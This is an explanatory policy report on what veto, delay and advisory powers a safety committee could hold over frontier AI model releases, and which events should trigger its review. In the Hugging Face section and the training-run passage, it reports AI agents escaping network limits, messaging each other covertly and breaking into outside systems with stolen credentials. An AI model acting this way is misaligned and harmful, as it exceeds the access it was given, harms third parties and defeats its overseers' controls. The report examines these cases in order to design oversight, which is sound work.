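# Veto, delay and escalation powers for safety committees over AI model releases

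## How a model release is decided, and what powers a safety committee could hold

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model close to the limit of what anyone can currently build. A few companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic, train these models and sell access to them. Before each launch, the chief executive or an officer picked by the chief executive usually decides whether the model is safe enough for outsiders to use.

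A law could bring a second body into that decision by requiring every developer of frontier models to have a safety committee that reviews releases for safety. The committee could sit inside the company or its parent, on the board or below it. The legislature would then have to specify what the committee can do when it disagrees with management, meaning the chief executive and the officers who would otherwise decide. The options range from a right to give advice to a right to block the release.

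A release here means making a model available to people outside the developer. Internal deployment is the developer's own use of the model, including in tests and research, and can start well before a release. A model has open weights if the developer publishes its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns inputs into outputs. Anyone can then copy and run the model, and the developer cannot take it back.

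### From training to release

After training, a developer knows only roughly what its model can do, so the first step is to test it. Testers try to find out how much the model could do on its own or in the hands of someone with bad intentions, including whether it can find and exploit software flaws or give expert help with a biological weapon. They compare the results with thresholds the developer set beforehand, and a model that crosses a threshold needs extra protection before the developer proceeds.

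These protections, or safeguards, can include training the model to refuse certain requests, running a separate filter over what users type and what the model returns, watching accounts for signs of abuse, and guarding the weights against theft. Testers then attack the safeguards, looking for a bypass, which is a way to word or split up a forbidden request so that it gets through. If they find one, it may well be late, when the launch date is already fixed.

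Staff gather all this in a risk report, which covers what the model can do, how well the safeguards held up and what risk remains, and send it to whoever decides. Besides approving or refusing the release, management can leave out a feature, tighten the limits on use, or open access in stages, first to outside testers and chosen customers and eventually to the general public. Staged access gives the developer time to notice problems and withdraw the model, which becomes impossible once the weights are open.

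### Who decides, and why a law might add a committee

*As Anthropic Goes Public* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) examines who makes the final decision at OpenAI and Anthropic. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the risks and recommends safeguards, and then the chief executive, Sam Altman, or his designee decides. However, the Safety and Security Committee of OpenAI's nonprofit parent can halt a release under an agreement with California's attorney general. At Anthropic, an independent trust can appoint four of the seven directors and the founders hold 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters, but the prospectus for the company's November 2026 share offering does not make clear who has the final say over a powerful and possibly dangerous model. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told Stokel-Walker he did not think he had seen any explicit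 mandate to defer to the board.

The case for a committee is that the chief executive, who decides on a release, is responsible for revenue and launch dates as well as safety, and the staff who give safety advice work for that same executive. A committee with a legal basis would have a right to see the test results and would put its opinion on record, and management could not skip it when short of time.

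A legislature might also prefer a committee to a government licence because much of the expertise is inside the companies. California's existing law is based on the same observation. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report, describes that law as relying on developers to design their own risk management and disclose the evidence behind it, while government bodies check their claims.

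However, an in-house committee shares the company's interests. Many directors of OpenAI's nonprofit also sit on the board of its commercial company, and Ellen Aprill, a professor emerita of tax law, told Stokel-Walker that "it's hard not to be dazzled by the potential for profits". Formal powers can also fail under pressure. OpenAI's board dismissed Altman in November 2023, but he returned four days later after a revolt by employees and heavy pressure from investors, and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving. The episode is only indirect evidence about release decisions, since an independent review attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust, not worries about safety. But a committee that stopped a profitable launch would have to expect resistance from employees and investors.

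### The range of powers

A law could give a safety committee any of five powers, here in rough order of strength.

- *Advice.* The committee reviews the release and gives management its opinion. Management may ignore it and need not tell anyone.
- *Comply-or-explain.* Management may depart from the committee's advice, but only if it publishes its reasons.
- *Suspensory hold.* The committee can delay the release for a fixed time. When the time runs out the release may go ahead, unless someone else (a court, say, or a regulator) has stopped it.
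- *Veto that the full board can override.* The committee's refusal binds the chief executive, but the company's directors can vote to release anyway.
- *Binding veto.* Neither management nor the full board can lawfully set the refusal aside on its own.

The order is rough because the effect of each power depends heavily on the details. A three-month hold could hurt a developer far more than a veto that a friendly board lifts the same day.

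A legislature can add an override notice to any of the five powers. The notice is a compulsory report to a regulator that management or the full board has decided to release a model against the committee's decision or advice. If the committee can only advise, the notice would be the only legal consequence of ignoring its advice. Under comply-or-explain, the notice would give the regulator details that a developer cannot safely publish, such as how a bypass works. A developer that broke a hold would have to report that it was releasing early. Under a binding veto, overriding the committee is itself unlawful, so the developer would be reporting its own breach.

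### What the law requires as of December 2026

Three American states have enacted laws on frontier models. *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), the American Enterprise Institute's comparison of the three, describes them as oversight based on transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. None of these is a power to stop a release, though each relates to how a developer decides whether to release a model.

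California's SB 53 came first and has been in force since January 2026. The law, reproduced as *California SB 53* (2025) in AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations and puts the heaviest duties on developers with annual revenue above $500 million. These developers must write, publish and comply with a "frontier AI framework" that describes how they manage catastrophic risk. The framework must cover ten subjects. One is how the developer reviews its risk assessments and safeguards "as part of the decision to deploy" a model or to use it extensively inside the company. Another is the internal governance that keeps these processes working.

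The act does not specify who carries out the review or what happens if the reviewers object. A framework in which the chief executive alone reads the risk report and decides would seem to satisfy the act's wording.

The developer must also publish a transparency report, with summaries of its risk assessments and their results, by the time it deploys a new model. It can publish the report at launch, so the duty creates no waiting period. The act does not count access as deployment if the developer gives it to a third party mainly for developing or evaluating the model. An outside laboratory can therefore test a model before the legal duties apply, but a preview for a few paying customers triggers them.

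New York's legislature first passed a stronger version of its Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in June 2025, which would have barred releases that pose certain risks, according to Carnegie Endowment (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only with an agreement to amend it. Her memorandum objected that the bill imposed broad obligations without enough specificity. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the amendments as aligning the act with California's. The amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, drops the ban on risky releases and repeats California's list of subjects almost word for word, except that the developer must describe "in detail" how it handles them.

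Illinois followed in 2026 with SB 315, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which adopts the same framework and adds a yearly audit by an independent third party. The auditor must assess the developer's internal controls, including its "designation and empowerment of senior personnel" responsible for carrying them out. This requirement is the closest any of the three statutes comes to testing whether safety staff have real authority. However, an auditor could criticise a committee that management routinely ignores only after the event.

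| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start of main duties | January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 for disclosure statement and whistleblower rules; 1 January 2028 for framework and audit |
| Framework must cover the review behind a release decision | Yes | Yes, "in detail" | Yes |
| Due by the time of release | Transparency report | Transparency report; current disclosure statement on file | Transparency report; current disclosure statement on file |
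| Yearly outside audit | No | No | Yes |
| Highest penalty for breaking the developer's own framework | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| In-house committee with power to stop a release | No | No | No |

A large developer cannot lawfully deploy a model in New York or Illinois without a disclosure statement. The statement gives the developer's names, addresses, main owners and contact persons, but contains nothing about the safety of any particular model.

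None of the three state laws requires a developer to have an in-house committee or gives such a committee the power to stop or delay a release. A developer could create that power by writing a committee veto into its framework. Releasing a model over the veto would then violate the framework, and the state's attorney general could seek a civil penalty. This gives a voluntary veto some legal backing, but not much, because the developer can rewrite the framework at any time as long as it publishes the change and a justification within 30 days.

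Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the three states' rules a de facto national standard, since developers will operate their models in those states as well as elsewhere. In Congress, a discussion draft of June 2026 would turn the states' approach into federal law, according to GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Divergence and Convergence in AI Regulation*.

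The European Union regulates the same class of models through its AI Act, whose duties for general-purpose models with "systemic risk" have applied since August 2025. Providers must evaluate these models, assess and reduce their risks, and report serious incidents. A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out one way to comply and is stricter on release decisions than the American statutes. A company that signs the Code commits to putting a model on the market only if it has judged the systemic risks acceptable. It also commits to assigning responsibility for overseeing its risk management, which it can give to a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee.

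However, the company itself judges what is acceptable, and it can meet the oversight commitment with a committee that has no vote on releases. The European Commission holds the power to demand a model's withdrawal. Rules in both Europe and the United States rely mainly on the published framework. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington, finds signs of an emerging consensus on this approach and cites bills in Michigan and Massachusetts as further examples.

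### A worked case

The following case is invented, with round figures to keep the arithmetic simple. It shows how each of the five powers would apply to the same problem.

| Day | Event |
|---|---|
| −10 | The safety committee receives the test file for a new model |
| −6 | A test shows that users can bypass a safeguard against cyber misuse |
| 0 | Planned release |
| 20 | A rival plans to launch its own model |

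Each day of delay costs the developer $20 million. At that rate, holding the model back until the rival's launch would cost $400 million. A flat daily cost is a simplification, because the loss would probably jump if the rival got to market first. The committee has ten days to review the file but only six to consider the most important fact. The case doesn't specify how long a repair would take, because the committee probably wouldn't know that on day −6.

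Suppose the developer is covered by California's current law, SB 53, and its framework leaves the decision to the chief executive. The law does not require anyone to wait. By day 0 the developer must publish its summaries, and it may not make a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk. The summaries may not have to mention the bypass, because a cyberattack counts as a catastrophic risk under the act only if the model acts without meaningful human oversight and a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion in damage. A break-in in which a criminal directs the model step by step appears to fall outside that definition.

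Suppose instead that the framework gives the committee a veto, the committee uses it on day −5, and management releases the model on day 0 anyway. The highest penalty for a single violation is $1 million, as much as the developer loses in 72 minutes of delay. Management might avoid the penalty by amending the framework on day −4 to remove the veto. It would then have until day 26, six days after the rival's launch, to publish the amendment and its justification.

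An employee whose job is to assess these risks could object through the anonymous internal channel that SB 53 requires, or go to the attorney general. The act forbids retaliation if the employee had reasonable cause to believe there was a substantial danger or a breach of the law. But the company need only share reports from the internal channel with its officers and directors once a quarter, and this decision is due ten days after the file arrives.

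## Which events should trigger the committee's authority

A law has to name the trigger, the event that starts the committee's authority. Until the trigger occurs, the committee has no right to see test results or delay anything. In the worked case, the committee receives the test file ten days before the planned release.

A late trigger gives the committee a finished model and a fixed launch date, while an early one, such as the start of a training run, gives it little to review because there are no test results yet. In the worked case, an earlier trigger would have given the committee more time to study the model, but the committee would have learned of the bypass sooner only if the developer had also run its tests earlier.

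### How existing laws define deployment

Under California's SB 53, in the text kept by AGORA, a developer deploys a model by making it "available to a third party for use, modification, copying, or combination with other software", regardless of the price, the number of users or what the launch is called. The law exempts access whose "primary purpose" is developing or evaluating the model, but a developer could easily stretch this exemption. For example, it could sign up 200 companies as evaluators, ask each for a feedback form and argue that it has not deployed anything.

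SB 53 also requires a transparency report for a "substantially modified" version of an existing model. The developer describes in its own framework how it decides whether a change is substantial.

New York's amended RAISE Act also ties its transparency report to deployment. The EU AI Act borrows its terms from product law. "Placing on the market" means the first supply of a model on the EU market, while "making available" means any supply, paid or free, for distribution or use there in the course of a commercial activity. If only first supply triggered the committee's authority, a developer could argue that a new version of a model already on the market needs no review.

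None of these terms covers a developer's use of its own model. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* describes the law as focused on the deployment stage, but the law also requires large developers to report on internal use. They must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule they set.

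### Triggers before release

The earliest possible trigger is the start of a large training run. This would cover harm that a model could do during training. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* describes a model that exploited a network misconfiguration in September 2026 to reach the live internet during training. But at the start of a run the committee could review only forecasts and security plans. This trigger would also miss models that improve by other means. OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* notes that the company can now sometimes improve models without major new training runs. A developer could also split one run into several smaller ones, so the law would have to add up their computing power, as SB 53 does when it counts later fine-tuning towards its threshold. California's SB 1047, which the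 governor vetoed in 2024, included safety procedures before training. The law firm ZwillGen lists these among the stricter requirements that SB 53 leaves out.

Internal deployment is another possible trigger, because employees may give a model access to code, credentials and company systems long before any customer sees it. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that limited internal use of a model built for long tasks revealed new kinds of failure that existing pre-deployment tests had missed, and that the company paused access. That is a good reason to review internal deployment, but a committee reviewing the model on its first day would have relied on those same tests. A developer could also avoid this trigger by describing the use as research or keeping the group of users small. SB 53's framework duty encourages keeping the group small because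 it refers to "extensive" internal use. It would be better to base the trigger on what the model can access, because one employee can connect an agent (a model set up to carry out tasks with tools) to an entire network.

Giving outside testers access to a model carries some risk of leaks and accidents, but a full review beforehand would delay the evidence the committee needs. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) describes OpenAI's plan to have government agencies and independent organisations test Astra, its next model at the time, before deployment. Notifying the committee would be enough, provided the testers use the model only for testing. Without that condition, a developer could avoid a full review by calling its first customers testers.

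### Triggers at release

Limited customer access is the first point at which outsiders use the model for their own purposes. The number of customers is a poor guide to the danger. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that on 5 November 2026 OpenAI gave a small group of vetted customers a model built to find and exploit software flaws. OpenAI planned to extend access over the following weeks to all approved customers of the same security programme. A trigger at limited access would catch the initial release but could miss the expansion, when people the committee never considered get the model. The usual way to avoid the trigger would be to call the launch a preview or a pilot.

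General availability through an app or API exposes the model to the largest number of people who might misuse it. It is also easy to recognise if the developer announces it, but a company could keep a product in "beta" for a year while adding customers every week. By the time the model is open to everyone, the developer may have signed contracts that make a refusal by the committee very expensive.

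Publication of open weights needs its own trigger because the developer cannot recall the model afterwards. A committee may have approved the model for use through an interface, where the developer can filter requests and close accounts, but anyone who downloads the weights can avoid both protections. The trigger should also cover any other transfer of weights outside the developer's control, or a company could avoid it by licensing them to fifty partners instead of publishing them. It would still not cover models whose weights stay under the developer's control.

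### Triggers after release

A major update or a fine-tune, meaning further training for a narrower purpose, can give a model abilities it did not have when the committee reviewed it. If only a new major version number triggers a review, a developer can easily avoid one by calling the result version 4.1 instead of 5. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company's own policy on severe risks, uses capability instead of version numbers and covers incremental updates with "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". But the developer has to test an update to find out whether it qualifies. Small updates can also add up to a large one, so each update should be compared with the last version the committee reviewed, not the last one the developer released.

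A new tool or permission might let an unchanged model run code, send emails or spend money. A developer can present such a change as an ordinary product feature. A trigger based on these changes would cover only the permissions that the developer itself grants, because customers can connect their own tools without telling anyone.

Removing a safeguard is the quickest change to make and perhaps the easiest to overlook. An engineer can loosen a filter in an afternoon and describe the work as reducing false alarms, so the law would have to cover weakening a safeguard as well as removing it. The trigger would still miss a safeguard that stops working because users have found a bypass. It would also catch a lot of routine testing, since developers switch safeguards off to measure what a model can do.

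### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. They were taking a cybersecurity test and looking for material that would help them solve it. The dates below come from OpenAI's technical report on the incident.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 8–13 May | During training, an agent tries to reach the internet through a shared software service. Others begin leaving messages for each other there. |
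| 26 May | Agents have reached the internet through the service. Around this time an internal team notices message-board activity and forbidden internet access. |
| 26–27 June | Agents in a cyber evaluation gain administrator rights over the service. An alert leads staff to the evaluation, but the on-call team advises that they need not stop it. |
| 4–6 July | The agents' activity crashes the service. OpenAI finds the compromise, takes the service offline and makes repairs. |
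| 7 July | OpenAI resumes its cyber evaluations. |
| 8–10 July | Agents regain internet access and find Hugging Face users' credentials. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 19–21 July | OpenAI investigates a new alert, connects its agents to the attack and discloses it. |

OpenAI concedes that, with hindsight, some early signals could have led to an earlier response. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) says the company missed several warnings and failed to act on them. Outsiders have checked the account of May and June less than the account of the attack. According to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI asked the research organisations METR and Redwood to examine only 7 to 13 July.

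A release-only trigger would have failed here. The model behind most of the attack was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release, so the committee would never have reviewed it. The second model, GPT-5.6 Sol, was sold commercially, but the agents in the tests ran without the filters and other protections that customers get, so a committee that approved the commercial version would have learned little about the tests.

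The other triggers would have done better, though not by much.

| Trigger | What it would have brought before a committee |
|---|---|
| Start of a large training run | Plans for the research model, before the first warning signs |
| Internal deployment | The research model, if the law counted research use by a small group |
| Access for outside testers | Nothing about the research model |
| Limited customer access or general availability | At most the protected version of GPT-5.6 Sol |
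| Publication of open weights | Nothing |
| Major update or fine-tune | Perhaps the research model's extra training in persistence and teamwork |
| New tool or permission | The agents' access to the software service, which would have looked routine |
| Removal of a safeguard | The plan to run cyber tests without the usual filters |

The decision to resume on 7 July most needed a second opinion, and none of these triggers would have clearly covered it. That suggests adding a trigger for restarting work after a model has escaped a limit on its access. It could have applied in late May, when an internal team had noticed the forbidden internet access, and again after the July outage.

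Staff would still have to stop the activity first, and the committee would then decide whether and how work could resume. The agents gained administrative access to several groups of Hugging Face's servers less than 13 hours after they could first run code on its systems, and a committee can't meet and decide that quickly. OpenAI now expects its teams to pause an activity if they cannot establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Business Today reports that when the company replayed the July records through its new monitoring, the first alert came more than 30 hours before the breach.

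A committee might have decided badly. OpenAI acknowledges in its report that the leaders responsible for incident response did not grasp the significance of the agents' messages in early July, and they would presumably have given a committee the same incomplete picture. It is also not publicly known whether OpenAI's own Safety and Security Committee (SSC) heard about the earlier failures.

SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident would be too narrow to serve as a restart trigger. Three of its four categories require death, injury or harm from a catastrophic risk. The fourth requires a model to use deception against its developer's controls in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk. A restart trigger should depend on the escape itself, whether or not anyone has suffered harm. The existing quarterly reporting schedule would also be too slow, because the attack ended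 66 days after the first sign on 8 May, which is less than one reporting period.

### OpenAI's two frameworks

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* covers every frontier model the company plans to deploy externally, as well as significant agents "deployed only internally" if they substantially advance the capability frontier. It also applies when a change, such as new features or published weights, makes an earlier assessment out of date. Models with "High" capability need adequate safeguards before deployment, and those with "Critical" capability, which could create a new kind of severe threat, also need them during development.

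OpenAI uses its *Frontier Governance Framework* to comply with SB 53 and the European Code of Practice. The framework's risk process applies to models "deployed externally, and in some cases internally", but for internal deployment it covers only risks from circumventing oversight. Advocates from two groups critical of OpenAI's restructuring, writing as Not For Private Gain (2026), call the framework a watered-down version of the older policy. They stress that California can penalise OpenAI for breaking this narrower framework, which casts doubt on commitments found only in the older policy.

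The critics are right about the wording. SB 53 requires a framework that addresses catastrophic risk from internal use in general, "including" the risk that a model circumvents oversight, but OpenAI's text mentions only circumvention. OpenAI replies that the two documents work together and that the *Preparedness Framework* covers practices beyond the legal minimum. In the Hugging Face attack, agents got around controls, so even the narrower document might have applied.

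Wider scope did not prevent the attack. The *Preparedness Framework* was in force throughout, but a research model similar in size to GPT-5.6 Sol might not count as a substantial advance. For cyber risk at the High level, the framework requires safeguards against a misaligned model (one that pursues aims its developer did not intend) only for "large-scale" internal deployment, and few employees used this model. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of the 2025 text, welcomed the attention to internal deployment but argued that the framework wasn't much of a commitment because it did not specify how sure OpenAI had to be that its safeguards worked.

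OpenAI has since moved its checks earlier. Its *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, and requires a safety review before the model moves to the next stage. This is close to what a law with early triggers would require. However, the post says only that the SSC "may" oversee the resulting decisions, and the company can change the procedure at any time.

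### Keeping the workload manageable

The main objection to early triggers is that they would require too many reviews. Frontier developers constantly train, test and adjust models, and the SSC, for example, consists of part-time board members. If every experiment needed their approval, they would either hold up research or approve requests they had not read. Some of the delayed research would be safety work, such as the cyber tests that OpenAI runs without filters, partly to learn which safeguards a model needs.

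Sorting events by risk would remove most of this load. Suppose a developer has 300 possible triggers a year and each full review takes two days. The committee would need 600 working days to review them all, but only 30 if safety staff could clear 95% of them and leave it the other 15. These figures are invented, but the saving doesn't depend on the exact numbers.

Developers can sort releases by capability, as OpenAI does with its High and Critical levels, or by change in risk. Under the second approach, a model that is no more dangerous than one already reviewed can go ahead on a written certificate from safety staff. A fine-tune for hospital billing would normally qualify. METR's (2025) template for safety frameworks, based mainly on the European Code of Practice, has a section for "similarly safe or safer models".

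Both methods depend on the developer's tests, and a hurried team could have described the Hugging Face research model as similar to GPT-5.6 Sol. So if the evidence is inconclusive, the event should go to the committee. OpenAI already applies a similar rule to capability, treating some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had. The committee should also be able to examine a sample of the certificates.

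Even certificates could be too slow for routine internal tests, so the committee could approve a whole class of tests in advance, with conditions on network access and monitoring. Researchers would then need further permission only if a model broke out or they wanted to change the conditions. The objection is much weaker with these limits, although a developer would still have to pay for enough safety staff to do the sorting.

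### A sample definition

A statute could use the following wording. "Covered model" means a frontier model as SB 53 defines it, including any version made from one.

> A developer must obtain the committee's review before it (a) gives anyone outside the developer access to a covered model, except a tester who uses it only for testing and about whom the committee has been notified; (b) transfers the model's weights outside its control; (c) lets the model act on systems outside a closed test environment, or runs it with safeguards switched off; (d) changes the model, its tools, permissions, safeguards or group of users in a way that could materially increase risk above the level last reviewed; or (e) resumes training, testing or use after the model has escaped a limit on its access. This requirement applies regardless of a release's name, version number or price. Safety staff may clear an event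 under (c) or (d) by certifying, with evidence, that it adds no material risk. The committee may approve a class of events in advance, with conditions.

The wording leaves out the start of a training run, when there is too little to review, but clause (e) covers an escape during training. The committee's options after its review depend on which power the law gives it.

Suppose a developer offers a free "research preview" to 40 companies, which use the model to write software and fill in a monthly survey. Under SB 53 the developer could argue that the preview's primary purpose is evaluation, but clause (a) requires a review because the companies are not using the model solely for testing.

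In the second case, a developer moves from version 4.1 to 4.1.1. The weights are the same, but the model can now make purchases and run programs on a customer's computer. This probably would not count as a substantially modified model under SB 53. But clause (d) covers the new permissions, and safety staff could hardly certify that these add no material risk, so the committee reviews the change despite the minor version number.

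The third developer plans a staged rollout of a model that can find serious software flaws, first to 20 vetted security firms and a month later to 2,000. The first stage needs a review under clause (a), and the second needs another under clause (d) because a hundred times as many firms could misuse the model or lose control of an account. The developer can avoid the second review by submitting the whole plan at the start. The committee could then approve both stages together, on the condition that the second goes ahead only if there is no serious misuse in the first month.

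## Advisory review and comply-or-explain disclosure

A committee that can only advise depends on management's willingness to listen. Comply-or-explain adds some public pressure, because management has to publish its reasons for not following the advice.

### Advice at OpenAI

OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group is a panel of company leaders that can only advise. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines its role, and no law requires the group to exist. Before each release or other deployment that the framework covers, the group receives a Capabilities Report with test results and notes on how to interpret them. For models that cross a danger threshold, staff also write a Safeguards Report, which lists the ways the model could cause severe harm, matches each with safeguards, and estimates how well the safeguards work and how much risk remains.

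The group can recommend deployment, ask for more evidence, or find the safeguards insufficient and propose changes. It can also consult outside experts. Its recommendation and reasons go to the chief executive or a delegate, who makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk.

The chief executive doesn't have to wait for the group's recommendation. Under the framework, the group cannot "filibuster", and leadership can decide without it. Leadership also appoints the members to one-year terms, so a member who keeps objecting to launches might not be reappointed. The board can still reverse the chief executive's decision.

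Outsiders learn little about the advice. OpenAI keeps internal records of it, and employees can request a summary. For major deployments, the company promises to publish its reasoning, with redactions where necessary, but it does not promise to disclose when the chief executive has rejected the group's recommendation. Readers of the launch documents may therefore be unable to tell whether the group supported the release. Aprill, the tax law professor, told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well a company is governed because the law requires so little disclosure.

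One clause of OpenAI's framework resembles comply-or-explain. If a rival releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if it publicly acknowledges the change, judges that overall risk does not meaningfully increase, and stays more protective than the rival.

These rules date from April 2025. In August, *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported that a revision was under way. In the 2025 text, OpenAI expected to update the rules before any model reached the Critical level. But OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, which gave Astra that rating on 1 September, still linked to the 2025 edition. Four weeks later, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described a framework for its newer practices as work in progress. In November, OpenAI wrote that its risk decisions "may be reviewed" with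 the Safety Advisory Group, which is looser than the 2025 text, where the group reviews every deployment in scope. None of these announcements replaces the 2025 rules.

Management can also ignore advice for months without outsiders noticing. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, cites a New York Times report that OpenAI executives dismissed internal safety warnings months before the company's models began hacking outside systems. Basu does not connect the warnings with the Safety Advisory Group, but executives could have dismissed a formal recommendation in the same way.

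### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a short voluntary agreement that uses the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what models can do and whether they behave as intended, during both training and deployment.
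2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work, receives reports from the internal teams and the auditors, and ensures that the company fixes the problems they find.

The fourth layer requires the committee to see that problems get fixed, but does not mention stopping a release. A committee could argue that it can't ensure a repair without holding the model back until engineers finish, and management could reply that it will repair the model after launch. Neither Mascellino nor Business Standard, which covers the layers in more detail, reports a rule for settling that disagreement.

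Neither account mentions a penalty. Mascellino notes that the accord creates no new regulatory requirements, and Trump called it "morally binding". According to Business Standard, the accord also leaves the companies to work out common standards among themselves, with no government-appointed auditor or single testing method. The signatories accepted that turning the measures into law may eventually make sense. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told reporters the accord was only "a start".

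The clearest follow-up so far concerns the third layer. In November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside evaluators, Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as saying the agreements support its commitments under the accord. However, both Anthropic and OpenAI had already promised to bring in outside evaluators when they signed the accord, so the accord may not have changed much.

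The evaluators also have less than the "employee-like access" that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September. An outside researcher objected that none of them can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for such work and that it expects to deepen the arrangements.

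None of these reports mentions a signatory creating a new board committee. OpenAI already had the SSC, whose power to halt releases goes well beyond the accord. OpenAI later proposed shared industry standards, suggesting that companies demonstrate adequate safeguards before a model passes a set capability limit, but it did not say who would enforce this.

### How comply-or-explain works

A law could require the following steps.

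1. The committee sends the chief executive a written recommendation with reasons. It has to be definite, for example "delay the release until the bypass is repaired", because management can't clearly depart from advice to "proceed with caution".
2. The chief executive follows the recommendation or signs a statement explaining why not.
3. The developer publishes the statement along with what the committee recommended.
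4. Outsiders react. Investors can sell their shares or question the directors, customers can postpone a purchase, and a regulator can ask for the evidence.

Comply-or-explain disclosure puts pressure on management through the reactions of those who read it. If management expects nobody to react, it can treat the committee's recommendation much as it would treat private advice.

### Evidence from the UK Corporate Governance Code

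The best-known example of comply-or-explain comes from British company law. Since the Cadbury Report of 1992, companies listed in London have had to state whether they follow a code of good governance and explain any departures. For example, the code recommends that the same person not be both chair and chief executive. A company may still combine the roles, but stock-market rules require it to give its reasons.

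*Corporate Governance in the UK* (Arcot, Bruno and Faure-Grimaud, 2010) examined 245 non-financial companies from 1998 to 2004. Compliance rose over the period, but companies that departed from the code often gave standard explanations that told investors little. The rise is hard to interpret because some companies may have complied just to avoid explaining themselves.

Using the same data, Arcot and Bruno also found in *One Size Does Not Fit All, After All* (2007) that companies with genuine reasons for departing from the code performed better than those that complied fully. This is a correlation, and well-run companies may write better explanations. Still, it suggests that a regulator shouldn't treat every departure as a failure.

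Explanations were often poor elsewhere in Europe too. A 2009 study, cited in the European Commission's 2011 green paper on corporate governance, found that companies gave insufficient explanations for more than 60% of their departures from governance codes. MacNeil and Li's *Comply or Explain* (2006) suggested that shareholders in large British companies tolerated departures from the UK code as long as financial performance was good.

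A frontier developer would probably face even less pressure from its shareholders. Shareholders in a typical British company can vote against its directors, but Anthropic's founders hold a majority of the vote on general matters. Investors also have less reason to object to a release if most of the harm would fall on other people. Outsiders can easily see whether one person is both chair and chief executive, but they usually can't check whether a safeguard against cyber misuse works. A company can also appoint a separate chair later, but it can't take back open weights after releasing them.

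Customers and regulators would have to apply more of the pressure. A bank that plans to connect a model to its own systems has good reason to care about a safety committee's warning, and may have staff who can understand it.

### What the explanation should contain

The British studies suggest that a bare duty to explain would produce a lot of boilerplate. For example, a developer might write something that could accompany any release, such as "We carefully considered the committee's recommendation and are confident that our safeguards are appropriate."

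A statute should therefore specify the contents. The explanation would have to state:

- what the committee recommended and which risk it was worried about
- which of its findings management disputes, and on what evidence
- what management has done to reduce the risk in the meantime
- whether and when management will carry out the recommendation.

A regulator could fine a developer for omitting one of these items, as it would for a missing form. It could also punish false statements, as SB 53 already allows for those about catastrophic risk. Penalising a weak reason is much harder, because the regulator would have to rule on a judgment that the law left to management. A simpler remedy is to let the committee publish a short reply. Management would be less likely to misdescribe the advice if the committee could correct the record the same day.

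Customers and regulators can do little with an explanation that appears after the release, especially if the model's weights are open. A law requiring the explanation a few days before release would give them time to ask questions, but it would also impose a short delay whenever management decides late. Three days would be a reasonable compromise for most releases, long enough for a large customer to postpone a purchase, though probably too short for an outside expert to repeat the tests.

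Some details, such as how a bypass works, must stay secret, and even naming the weak safeguard would tell attackers where to look. The public version could name the type of risk and leave out the method, while a regulator receives the full text in confidence. Similarly, developers may redact the documents they publish under SB 53 to protect trade secrets, public safety or security, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow and keep the full version for five years.

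Redaction could also hide embarrassing facts, but Apollo Research's terms with OpenAI include a useful limit. thezvi reports in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* that OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Apollo may also tell readers how the redactions affect its conclusions, and a safety committee should have the same right.

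The law should also require a yearly count of recommendations and departures. Otherwise the public would see only the departures and couldn't tell whether management had rejected three recommendations out of four or three out of forty.

### Arguments for and against

Comply-or-explain requires only a few pages of writing and doesn't delay a release, apart from any notice period. The decision stays with people who know the model, and they can reject a recommendation that is wrong or too cautious. A chief executive might also hesitate to sign a public statement that the safety committee opposed the launch.

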